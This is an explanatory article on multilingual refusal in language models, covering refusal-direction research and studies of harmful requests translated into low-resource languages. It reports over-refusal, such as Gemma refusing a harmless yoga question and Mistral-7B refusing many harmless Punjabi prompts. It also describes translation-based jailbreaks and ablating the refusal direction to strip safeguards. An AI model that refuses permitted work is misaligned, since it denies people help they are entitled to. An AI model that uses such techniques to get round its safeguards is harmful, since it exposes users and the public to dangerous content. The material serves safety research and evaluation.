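# Whether language models recognise harmful requests across languages, and why low-resource languages get past refusal

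## How researchers read harmfulness and refusal from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. This later stage, called safety training, is mostly in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that researchers had designed most alignment methods and tests for languages with plentiful data, above all English. *MPO* (2025), a paper on multilingual safety training, treats English as the dominant language of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, and English and Chinese as the dominant languages of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the research on refusal across languages uses these three models.

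What a model learns about refusing in English carries over only partly to other languages. A model that declines an English request for help with a crime will often comply with the same request in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers but little text on the web. This could be a failure of recognition, in which the model's internal state does not distinguish the Yoruba request from a harmless one, or a failure of action, in which the internal state does distinguish it but this does not lead to a refusal. (Recognition in this sense does not imply awareness.) The user sees the same reply either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell the two faults apart. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) calls them "observationally indistinguishable". A model that fails to recognise harm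 probably needs more training in the language, whereas one that recognises harm but fails to act on it may need only an adjustment.

### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B). The vector starts as a fixed code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers (28 in this model). In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP adds the result of processing the token's own vector. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

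Each activation vector is identified by its layer and token position. A 40-token prompt gives Qwen2.5-7B more than a thousand vectors, so researchers must choose which to read. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no vector before the end of a request can reflect the whole request. Chat models also wrap each request in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, read the activations at these "post-instruction" tokens. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, read the last token of the prompt at every layer. These positions suit comparisons between languages because the template tokens are the same whether the request is in English or Amharic, so any difference in their vectors must come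 from the text before them.

### A direction from harmless to harmful

The usual way to find harmfulness among thousands of numbers is to compare averages. A researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, and collects the vector at one address for each prompt. Let H be the mean vector of the harmful prompts and N the mean of the harmless ones. The difference-in-means direction is the line from N to H, scaled to length one:

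v = (H − N) / ‖H − N‖

A prompt x whose activation is h(x) then gets a harmfulness score, the length of its shadow on that line:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The prompts nearly always come from the same few English collections. AdvBench is a list of harmful instructions written to test attacks on chat models, and Alpaca is a large set of everyday instructions. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful prompts from AdvBench and three similar sets, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. Multilingual studies mostly translate this material. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for their dataset PolyRefuse in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*.

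An invented model with only two numbers per token shows the arithmetic.

| Prompt | h | s |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| English, harmful | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
| English, harmless | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| English, harmless | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| Yoruba, harmful | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Yoruba, harmful | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Yoruba, harmless | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| Yoruba, harmless | (1, −1) | −0.2 |

The English means are H = (4, 4) and N = (1, 0). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The first harmful prompt scores 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8, and the same calculation gives the scores in the other rows.

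A score describes a prompt and leaves the model as it was. To test whether behaviour depends on the direction, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes whatever part of a vector lies along v:

h ← h − v vᵀh

For the first harmful prompt this gives (3, 5) − 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36), whose score is zero. Every other prompt also ends with a score of zero, so the model can no longer tell harmful from harmless along this line, although anything it encodes at right angles to v survives. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

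h ← h + λv

With λ = 3, the Yoruba prompt moves from (3, 1) to (4.8, 3.4) and scores 5.6, the average for harmful English prompts. Arditi and colleagues added the full difference H − N, which is the same as setting λ to the length of that difference. In the example, λ would be 5, so the step would move the average harmless prompt onto the average harmful one.

### The single refusal direction in English

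Arditi and colleagues applied both operations to 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate direction at every layer and every post-instruction token. For each model, they used separate prompts to select the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. They then tested the selected direction on 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers ablated the direction at all layers and positions, refusal rates fell and the models wrote unsafe text. Adding the direction at a single layer raised refusal rates on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

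The intervention was fairly precise. Removing the direction lowered Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 79.9 to 79.8. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, fell from 61.8 to 59.5, perhaps because some of the test's questions come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-dimensional cones in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports clearly different directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance. But steering along any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion, whichever direction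 was used, as if they were all a single control.

Researchers also use different names for the vector, which is a more awkward problem for the multilingual debate. Arditi and colleagues called theirs a refusal direction because of its effect, but allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their data could hardly separate these possibilities, because in English the harmful prompts are also the ones that models refuse. Wang and colleagues call a vector constructed in the same way a refusal direction, while Aziz and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction. Some of the disagreement between the two groups comes from this difference in naming. Experiments summarised in *Minionese* (2026) have since extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

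### Probes, AUROC and the silhouette score

Like the difference in means, a linear probe reduces an activation to one number, w · h + b, but a fitting procedure such as logistic regression chooses the weights w and the offset b to separate labelled examples as well as possible. Balani and Panda fitted their probes on 450 prompts in a space of 3,584 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, some set of weights will almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a probe's performance is informative only on prompts outside the training set.

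Researchers commonly measure that performance with the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two harmful and two harmless Yoruba prompts in the table form four pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. In the fourth, the harmful prompt scores 1.4 and the harmless one 1.6. The AUROC for the English prompts is 1.

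AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when the model refuses none of the harmful prompts. Subtracting 3 from every English score in the table would leave the AUROC at 1. But the harmful prompts would then score 2.8 and 2.4, and a model that refuses only above 3.1, the midpoint between the two original English means, would answer both.

The figure also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Balani and Panda used prompt length alone as a score, and it separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.688. Some of what a probe detects in the standard datasets may therefore be unrelated to harm.

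The silhouette score measures how compact two clusters are relative to the gap between them. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the silhouette score is the average over all points, which lies between −1 and 1. The four English prompts in the example score about 0.47 despite their perfect AUROC, because the harmful prompts differ from one another in ways unrelated to v. Wang and colleagues report similar values for English in real models, with 0.50 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.39 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.31 in Gemma-2-9B. Yet Gemma complied with the fewest harmful English prompts of the three, 0.4 per cent, so a lower silhouette score in one model than in another does not by itself mean weaker refusal.

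### Training within a language and transferring from English

Researchers can train a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in Yoruba and test it on other Yoruba prompts, or they can train it on English and test it on Yoruba without adjusting it. Success within Yoruba shows that the activations contain the distinction, but not that the model uses it, since a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the reply. Successful transfer from English is stronger evidence for a shared representation, because it shows that the Yoruba distinction lies at least partly along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English, the language of most refusal training.

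Failed transfer is harder to interpret. The model may not encode the harm of a Yoruba request at all, or it may encode it along a different direction or at a different layer. Balani and Panda fitted their probes on English alone, so all their results for other languages test transfer from English. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten high-resource languages to obtain one direction, and compared it with directions estimated from a few examples in each target language. They also ablated the pooled direction and steered with it, which links the score to the model's behaviour in a way that a probe cannot.

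### What counts as a low-resource language

Developers seldom publish the mix of languages in their training data, so researchers estimate it, often using data from Common Crawl, which archives web pages on a large scale. Common Crawl uses a detector that can identify 160 languages to find each page's main language, then publishes each language's share of pages. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its collection has always leaned towards English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) sorts languages into tiers by their share of pages, and Aziz and colleagues use the same scheme. Languages above 1 per cent are high-resource, those from 0.1 to 1 per cent are medium-resource, and those below 0.1 per cent are low-resource.

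The other widespread scheme comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two research catalogues and the amount of unlabelled text, measured by Wikipedia pages. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88 per cent of the total, with virtually no data of either kind. Class 5 holds seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Swahili and Amharic are in class 2, Bengali in class 3 and Korean in class 4.

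The resulting tiers differ between studies. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) used the Joshi classes, treating 0 to 2 as low-resource, 3 as mid-resource and 4 to 5 as high-resource. Balani and Panda took their labels from the training data of NLLB-200, a translation system.

| Study | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Vietnamese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* | high | high | middle | – | – |
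| *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* | middle | middle | low | high | low |
| Aziz and colleagues | middle | middle | – | – | low |
| Balani and Panda | middle | middle | – | middle | low |

The same cut-offs can classify a language differently when the crawl changes. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) applied the 1 and 0.1 per cent cut-offs to the November 2024 crawl, which classified Bengali as a medium-resource language. They also note that Qwen, made by a Chinese company, was probably trained on more Chinese than the crawl suggests. The term is used inconsistently outside safety research too. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), which analysed 150 papers on language technology, found little agreement on what it means.

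An average over "low-resource languages" depends on which languages a study included. Aziz and colleagues used Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, while Balani and Panda used Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) includes languages lower on the resource scale, Tajik and Bashkir, which are in class 1, one class below Yoruba. Its third language, Belarusian, is in class 3 with Thai, which other studies count as middle-resource.

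## How often harmful requests succeed in low-resource languages

In 2023, several groups found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered harmful requests in some languages even though it almost always refused them in English. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, three researchers at Brown University translated the 520 AdvBench instructions into 12 languages with Google Translate, and translated GPT-4's replies back into English the same way. They labelled each reply by hand as engaging with the request, refusing it, or too unclear to count as either.

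The best-known result is that GPT-4 engaged with 79 per cent of harmful requests in at least one of four low-resource languages, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. The average success rate across the four languages was 35 per cent.

| Language | Engaged (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
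| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

Many studies report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. GPT-4's compliance rate for Hmong would be 95 per cent, the highest in the table, although it engaged with only 29 per cent of the Hmong requests. In many of the unclear cases, where it neither refused nor engaged, it only named the language or translated the request into English.

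*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages, three from each resource tier. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave unsafe answers to 4.3 per cent of the prompts in high-resource languages, 11.3 per cent in middle-resource languages and 14.9 per cent in low-resource ones. GPT-4's rates were 3.6, 4.1 and 10.2 per cent. These results are the source of the common claim that low-resource languages carry about three times the risk of high-resource ones.

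Unsafe rates varied a lot within tiers. ChatGPT's rate was 28.3 per cent in Bengali but 7.9 per cent in Swahili, the same as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's low-resource average would have been 8.3 per cent, below its middle-resource average. GPT-4's results fit the tiers better, since its rates in Bengali, Javanese and Swahili were all higher than in any middle-resource language.

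### Whether alignment training closes the gap

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, separated two problems that a single success rate mixes together: in low-resource languages, models give more harmful answers and also more irrelevant ones. They used GPT-4 to label each answer as harmful, harmless or irrelevant, and calculated two rates:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

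following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all answers

GPT-4's harmful rate, the share of its relevant answers that were harmful, was 0 to 2 per cent in nine high-resource languages and 25 to 38 per cent in nine low-resource languages. Its following rate, the share of all its answers that were relevant, was at least 98 per cent in the high-resource languages and 65 to 82 per cent in the low-resource ones. Because the harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, it overstates how often a user would get harmful material. In Igbo, for example, 38 per cent of the relevant answers were harmful, which is about 27 per cent of all answers.

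Shen and colleagues then tested whether alignment training removes either problem. They started from the base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, and trained it on safety data translated into high- and low-resource languages. One version used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Another added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores the answers and training favours high-scoring ones. They also tested Meta's own chat version.

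| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Before alignment, the two groups of languages differed by only 3 points in harmful rate. Every kind of training widened the difference because it worked better in the high-resource languages, even where the training data was balanced. For RLHF, the reward model partly explains this. It picked the better of two answers 63 per cent of the time in high-resource languages but only 49 per cent in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

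Shen and colleagues traced both problems to the shortage of low-resource text in pre-training. As support, they fine-tuned a version of Llama-2 that had received additional multilingual pre-training, and its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2 per cent instead of 70.6. But the rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, so the gap did not change. The extra text seems to have helped a little in both groups, which is weak evidence that its absence causes the gap.

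### Results on newer models

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to 200 plain requests from HarmBench, a more varied set than AdvBench. They class Korean as a middle-resource language and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as low-resource.

| Model | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
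|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 42.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 20.0 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |

The two commercial models were about as safe in the low-resource languages as in English, while the open models gave unsafe replies to up to half the requests. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) likewise found that plain translation has largely stopped working on the commercial models it tested, although that test used only 47 prompts. It also found that better translations succeeded more often, so some of the apparent safety in the least-resourced languages may come from garbled requests.

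A commercial model can still show a gap between languages in other conditions. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested models that could fetch a web page containing harmful material before answering. Across four commercial models, 17.7 per cent of harmful requests in English led to a harmful answer, compared with between 28.2 and 55.3 per cent in six other languages. The rates were high even in English because of the harmful material in the pages. One of the four models was Claude Sonnet 4, which Atil and colleagues had found equally safe in English and Swahili. Once it had fetched a page, 21.4 per cent of its answers to English requests were harmful, compared with 62.1 per cent of its answers to Swahili requests.

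*LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's smaller commercial model, refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba and 35 per cent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. Each language was tested with only 14 prompts, so a single reply changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points.

How often harmful requests succeed in Indian languages depends heavily on the model. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 280 prompts in English and five Indic languages. On average, 4.7 per cent of the English prompts produced a harmful reply, compared with 6.1 per cent in Hindi, about 10 per cent in Marathi and Assamese, and 21 to 22 per cent in Kannada and Gujarati. Llama-3-8B exceeded 45 per cent in Kannada and Gujarati, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely wrote anything harmful.

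A model can also refuse harmful requests more often in a low-resource language than in English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that, in the condition labelled as ordinary deployment, Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9 per cent of harmful prompts in English and 93.0 per cent in Kannada. But on the same test, Qwen3-32B refused 80.9 per cent in English and 63.8 per cent in Kannada.

In an August 2026 review, Lemofouet and colleagues concluded that the safety gap persists across the literature, but that African languages have few benchmarks for measuring it. They also argue that translated English prompts miss harms rooted in local culture. One study they reviewed found that GPT-OSS-20B, responding in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people, a failure that a translated copy of AdvBench would not reveal.

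### How researchers judge the replies

Few research teams can read all the languages they test, so the early studies translated every reply into English before labelling it. The MultiJail study checked its automatic judge, GPT-4, against people on a small pilot set and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But both the people and GPT-4 read the English translations, so their agreement is not evidence that the translations were accurate.

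Atil and colleagues found in preliminary tests that GPT-4o judged replies more accurately without back-translation, so they gave it the originals. Native speakers then checked samples in every language except Swahili, for which the team had not found an annotator. Nawal and colleagues found that labels for original and translated replies in low-resource languages agreed in 72 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the language and experiment. That much disagreement could explain some of the smaller differences between languages.

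In the most extensive human check, government AI safety institutes and partner bodies tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model judge's labels differed from the human annotators' on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages, reaching 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 18.9 per cent in Japanese. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. By the human labels, the safeguards in all languages came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results, a smaller gap than in most academic studies. The annotators also noticed that models avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would seem impolite. A judge that looks for an explicit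 "no" could miss these indirect refusals.

Incoherent and off-topic replies are harder to classify. They count as compliance in a study that measures non-refusal and as safe behaviour in one that measures harmful content. When Shukla and colleagues asked in Kannada for help with a phishing email, one reply gave facts about the Kannada language and the silk of Karnataka, without refusing or helping. At least 56 per cent of replies in Gujarati were of this kind, and the paper's average for English was the same. Shukla and colleagues interpret the Gujarati result as a breakdown specific to Indic languages. But half the prompts came from a collection that they acknowledge mostly produced hallucinated or misaligned replies, so the prompts may be responsible in both languages.

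A weak model can look safe for the same reason. Meta's Llama-2 chat model gave unsafe answers to only 1.7 per cent of MultiJail prompts in low-resource languages, far fewer than GPT-4 did, but another 33 per cent of its replies were invalid. In the table from Atil and colleagues, an incoherent reply lowers the unsafe rate just as a refusal does. This may be why Qwen2.5-7B appears safer in Swahili than the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

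Nawal and colleagues asked four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to summarise, in English, the goals of harmful requests. The models succeeded for 99 per cent of English requests, but for only 10 to 48 per cent of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. When the same models answered requests after fetching a page, 64.3 per cent of their answers were harmful in English, compared with 52.7 per cent in the other four languages. The estimated share of refusals stayed near 25 per cent, while unusable answers rose from 8 to 22 per cent. An automatic judge sorted the answers into these categories and no person checked its labels, but the results suggest that the small models gave fewer harmful answers in these languages mainly because they misunderstood more requests.

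### Why refusals of harmless requests matter

A model that refuses everything in a language it cannot read would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful prompts. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, Mistral-7B refused 61.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi, and the Qwen and Llama models refused around 22 to 33 per cent of harmless prompts in most languages. If Mistral-7B also refused 65 per cent of harmful Punjabi prompts, that rate would look respectable on such a test, but the model would hardly be distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

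Aziz and colleagues found that refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9 per cent in high-resource languages to 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. They also judged replies to harmless prompts, because a high refusal rate on its own is ambiguous. Gemma's 93 per cent refusal rate in Kannada, for example, could reflect good recognition of harm or a general tendency to refuse in Kannada. Refusal selectivity corrects for this by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones. It is 100 points for a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, and zero for a model that refuses both equally often.

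The same check can rule out the opposite error, in which a model becomes more willing to do whatever it is asked. In the retrieval experiment, the four commercial models fetched the page for about 95 per cent of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1 per cent in English to 73.3 per cent in Igbo. The gap between the two rates therefore shrank from 56.5 points to 22.0, almost entirely because the models refused fewer harmful requests.

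## The view that refusal is shared but harm is recognised weakly

One explanation for these failures is that a model refuses through the same internal mechanism in every language, but harmful requests outside English trigger it too weakly. Wang and colleagues argued for this at NeurIPS 2025. They argue that the refusal direction is nearly the same in every language where the model refuses reliably, but that the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts are closer together in some languages than in others. Where they are close together, a harmful request triggers refusal only weakly, and the model may answer it.

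The claim that refusal is shared has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, which Wang and colleagues call English-centric, a direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. In the stronger version, which they call universal, a direction computed from prompts in any other language, such as Thai or Chinese, would work just as well.

### The PolyRefuse dataset

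Wang and colleagues needed the same prompts in every language to compare directions between them. They used Google Translate to translate the usual English prompts, from AdvBench, two similar collections and Alpaca, into 13 languages that use seven writing systems. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test prompts in each of 14 languages, including English, along with separate prompts for computing and selecting the direction. They translated the models' replies back into English and used a classifier called WildGuard to label each one as refusal or compliance.

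The table shows the compliance rates, in per cent, for eight of the languages.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

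In the other six languages (Arabic, Dutch, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish), the rates ranged from 1.0 to 16.3 per cent. Yoruba's rate was far higher than any other language's in all three models, so Wang and colleagues call it "safety-misaligned" and limit their claim of universality to the languages in which models mostly refuse.

Yoruba is also the only clearly low-resource language in the set, so PolyRefuse's evidence about low-resource languages comes from one language. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. Ivanova has since repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

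Translation errors may exaggerate how much Yoruba differs from the other languages. Wang and colleagues translated the harmful prompts back into English and measured how much of the meaning had survived. Yoruba scored 72 out of 100, while the ten other languages they report scored between 82 and 91. They consider 72 good enough. But if a request loses its harmful meaning in translation, the model will represent it as harmless and answer it, just as it would if it recognised harm only weakly in Yoruba.

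### Removing and adding the shared direction

The main evidence for a shared mechanism comes from ablation. If refusal in Thai depended on a separate Thai mechanism, removing the English refusal direction would leave Thai refusals intact. Wang and colleagues removed this direction from models in four families (Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2), and compliance with harmful requests rose substantially across the languages they tested. Even Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had refused reliably in most languages, lost their refusals. Gemma-2-9B already answered 57 per cent of the harmful requests in Yoruba, and ablation raised this to 87 per cent.

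Removing the English direction from Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals of harmful English prompts from 99 to 2 per cent. It barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge (68.5 to 68.0), which suggests that refusals did not fall because the model was damaged. As a control, the researchers removed two other difference-in-means vectors, taken from different layers or token positions. One left refusals at 100 per cent. The other cut them to 55 per cent, but also lowered the score on a science test from 52.4 to 32.8. Removing an arbitrary difference between harmful and harmless prompts therefore does not have the same effect as removing the selected direction.

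To test whether refusal directions are universal, Wang and colleagues computed them from German, Chinese and Thai, which differ in family and script. Removing any one of these directions brought compliance close to or above 90 per cent in the other languages, on all three models in the table. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba also passed 90 per cent. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian transferred strongly too.

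A refusal direction computed from Yoruba transferred poorly to most languages, especially on Llama and Qwen. It did somewhat better on Gemma, which refuses Yoruba requests more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that a language yields a usable direction only if the model already refuses in it. This is plausible, because computing a refusal vector requires examples of refusal. It also means that a direction computed from English works in Yoruba to some extent but one computed from Yoruba does not work in English, which is closer to the English-centric claim than to the universal one.

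Adding the direction should have the opposite effect. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai at one layer did reduce compliance to nearly zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception, and adding the English direction to Gemma reduced its compliance in Yoruba only from 58 to 28 per cent. If a weak signal were the whole problem, adding the signal should have restored most of the refusals, but it restored about half. Adding the direction more strongly might have restored more. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that it is hard to induce refusal in a language where safety alignment "does not exist". This explanation goes beyond weak recognition, since it implies that something is also missing between the signal and the refusal.

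The addition test covered only harmful prompts. Arditi and colleagues found, with the question about yoga, that adding a refusal direction also makes a model refuse harmless requests. The lower compliance rate in Yoruba therefore shows that the English direction can cause refusals there, but not that Gemma became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Parallel directions with less separation

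To find out why the directions transfer, Wang and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Unrelated vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. Each language's refusal direction was highly similar to the difference between the harmful and harmless means in the other languages. The similarity peaked near the layers from which the researchers had extracted the directions: around layer 12 in Llama, 15 to 19 in Qwen and 19 to 23 in Gemma.

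However, cosine similarity ignores length, so two languages can have parallel directions but very different amounts of separation. In the invented model with two numbers per token, the average harmful Yoruba prompt is (2, 1) and the average harmless one is (0.5, 0.5), a difference of (1.5, 0.5). The cosine between this difference and the English direction is 0.82, so the two are roughly parallel. But along the English direction, the Yoruba averages are only 1.3 apart, compared with 5 for the English averages. With the same refusal threshold of 3.1, the model refuses both harmful English prompts and answers both harmful Yoruba prompts, which score 2.6 and 1.4. Adding 3 to every Yoruba score would push both harmful prompts over the threshold, but also one of the two harmless prompts.

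Wang and colleagues believe that real models behave similarly. They plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which the data vary most. In English, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate clusters. In the other languages the clusters were less distinct, especially in Llama, and the harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones. The silhouette scores for English, German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese seemed to confirm this, since English had the highest score in every model.

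They then tested whether this intermediate position affects behaviour. In German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese, they computed the vector from the average refused harmful prompt to the average answered one. Subtracting it from answered prompts lowered compliance from 100 per cent to between 0 and 25 per cent. Adding it to refused prompts raised compliance from zero to between 20 and 38 per cent on Qwen and Gemma, and to between 21 per cent (Chinese) and 100 per cent (Russian) on Llama.

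This experiment shows that a prompt's position between the clusters affects the reply. It is weaker evidence about recognition, because a vector from refused to answered prompts will include whatever produces the refusal, as well as any difference in how strongly the model recognises the requests as harmful. Some of the averages may also come from very few prompts. For example, Gemma answered only 8 of the 572 harmful German requests in the test set (1.4 per cent). The experiment also left out Yoruba, which had by far the most failures.

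This account reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. English interventions work in nearly every language, which suggests that safety training has generalised, but harmful requests succeed more often outside English, which suggests that it has not. Both can be true if languages share a refusal direction but differ in how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along it. The remedy would then be to increase that separation in the weaker languages, using the refusal mechanism the model already has.

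### How alignment changes the separation

If safety training creates the separation mainly in English, comparing a model before and after that training should show it. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, made this comparison for six models. They examined a seventh, Phi-4, only after training because its developer had not released the earlier version. For each of four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and German), they used 5,000 sentences, half of them toxic, and reduced the final-layer activations with PCA.

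In Llama-2-7B, with the data reduced to two dimensions, the share of the variance explained by whether a sentence was toxic rose from 0.8 to 61.2 per cent in English. It rose much less in the other languages, by 27 percentage points in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese.

Two dimensions captured only about half of the variation, so Verma and Bharadwaj used ten for their main comparison of the models. The table gives the silhouette scores before and after training.

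| Model | English | Hindi | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.01 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.13 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.03 → 0.32 | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.04 → 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 0.00 → 0.09 | 0.04 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
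| Gemma-3 | 0.08 → 0.39 | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.13 |

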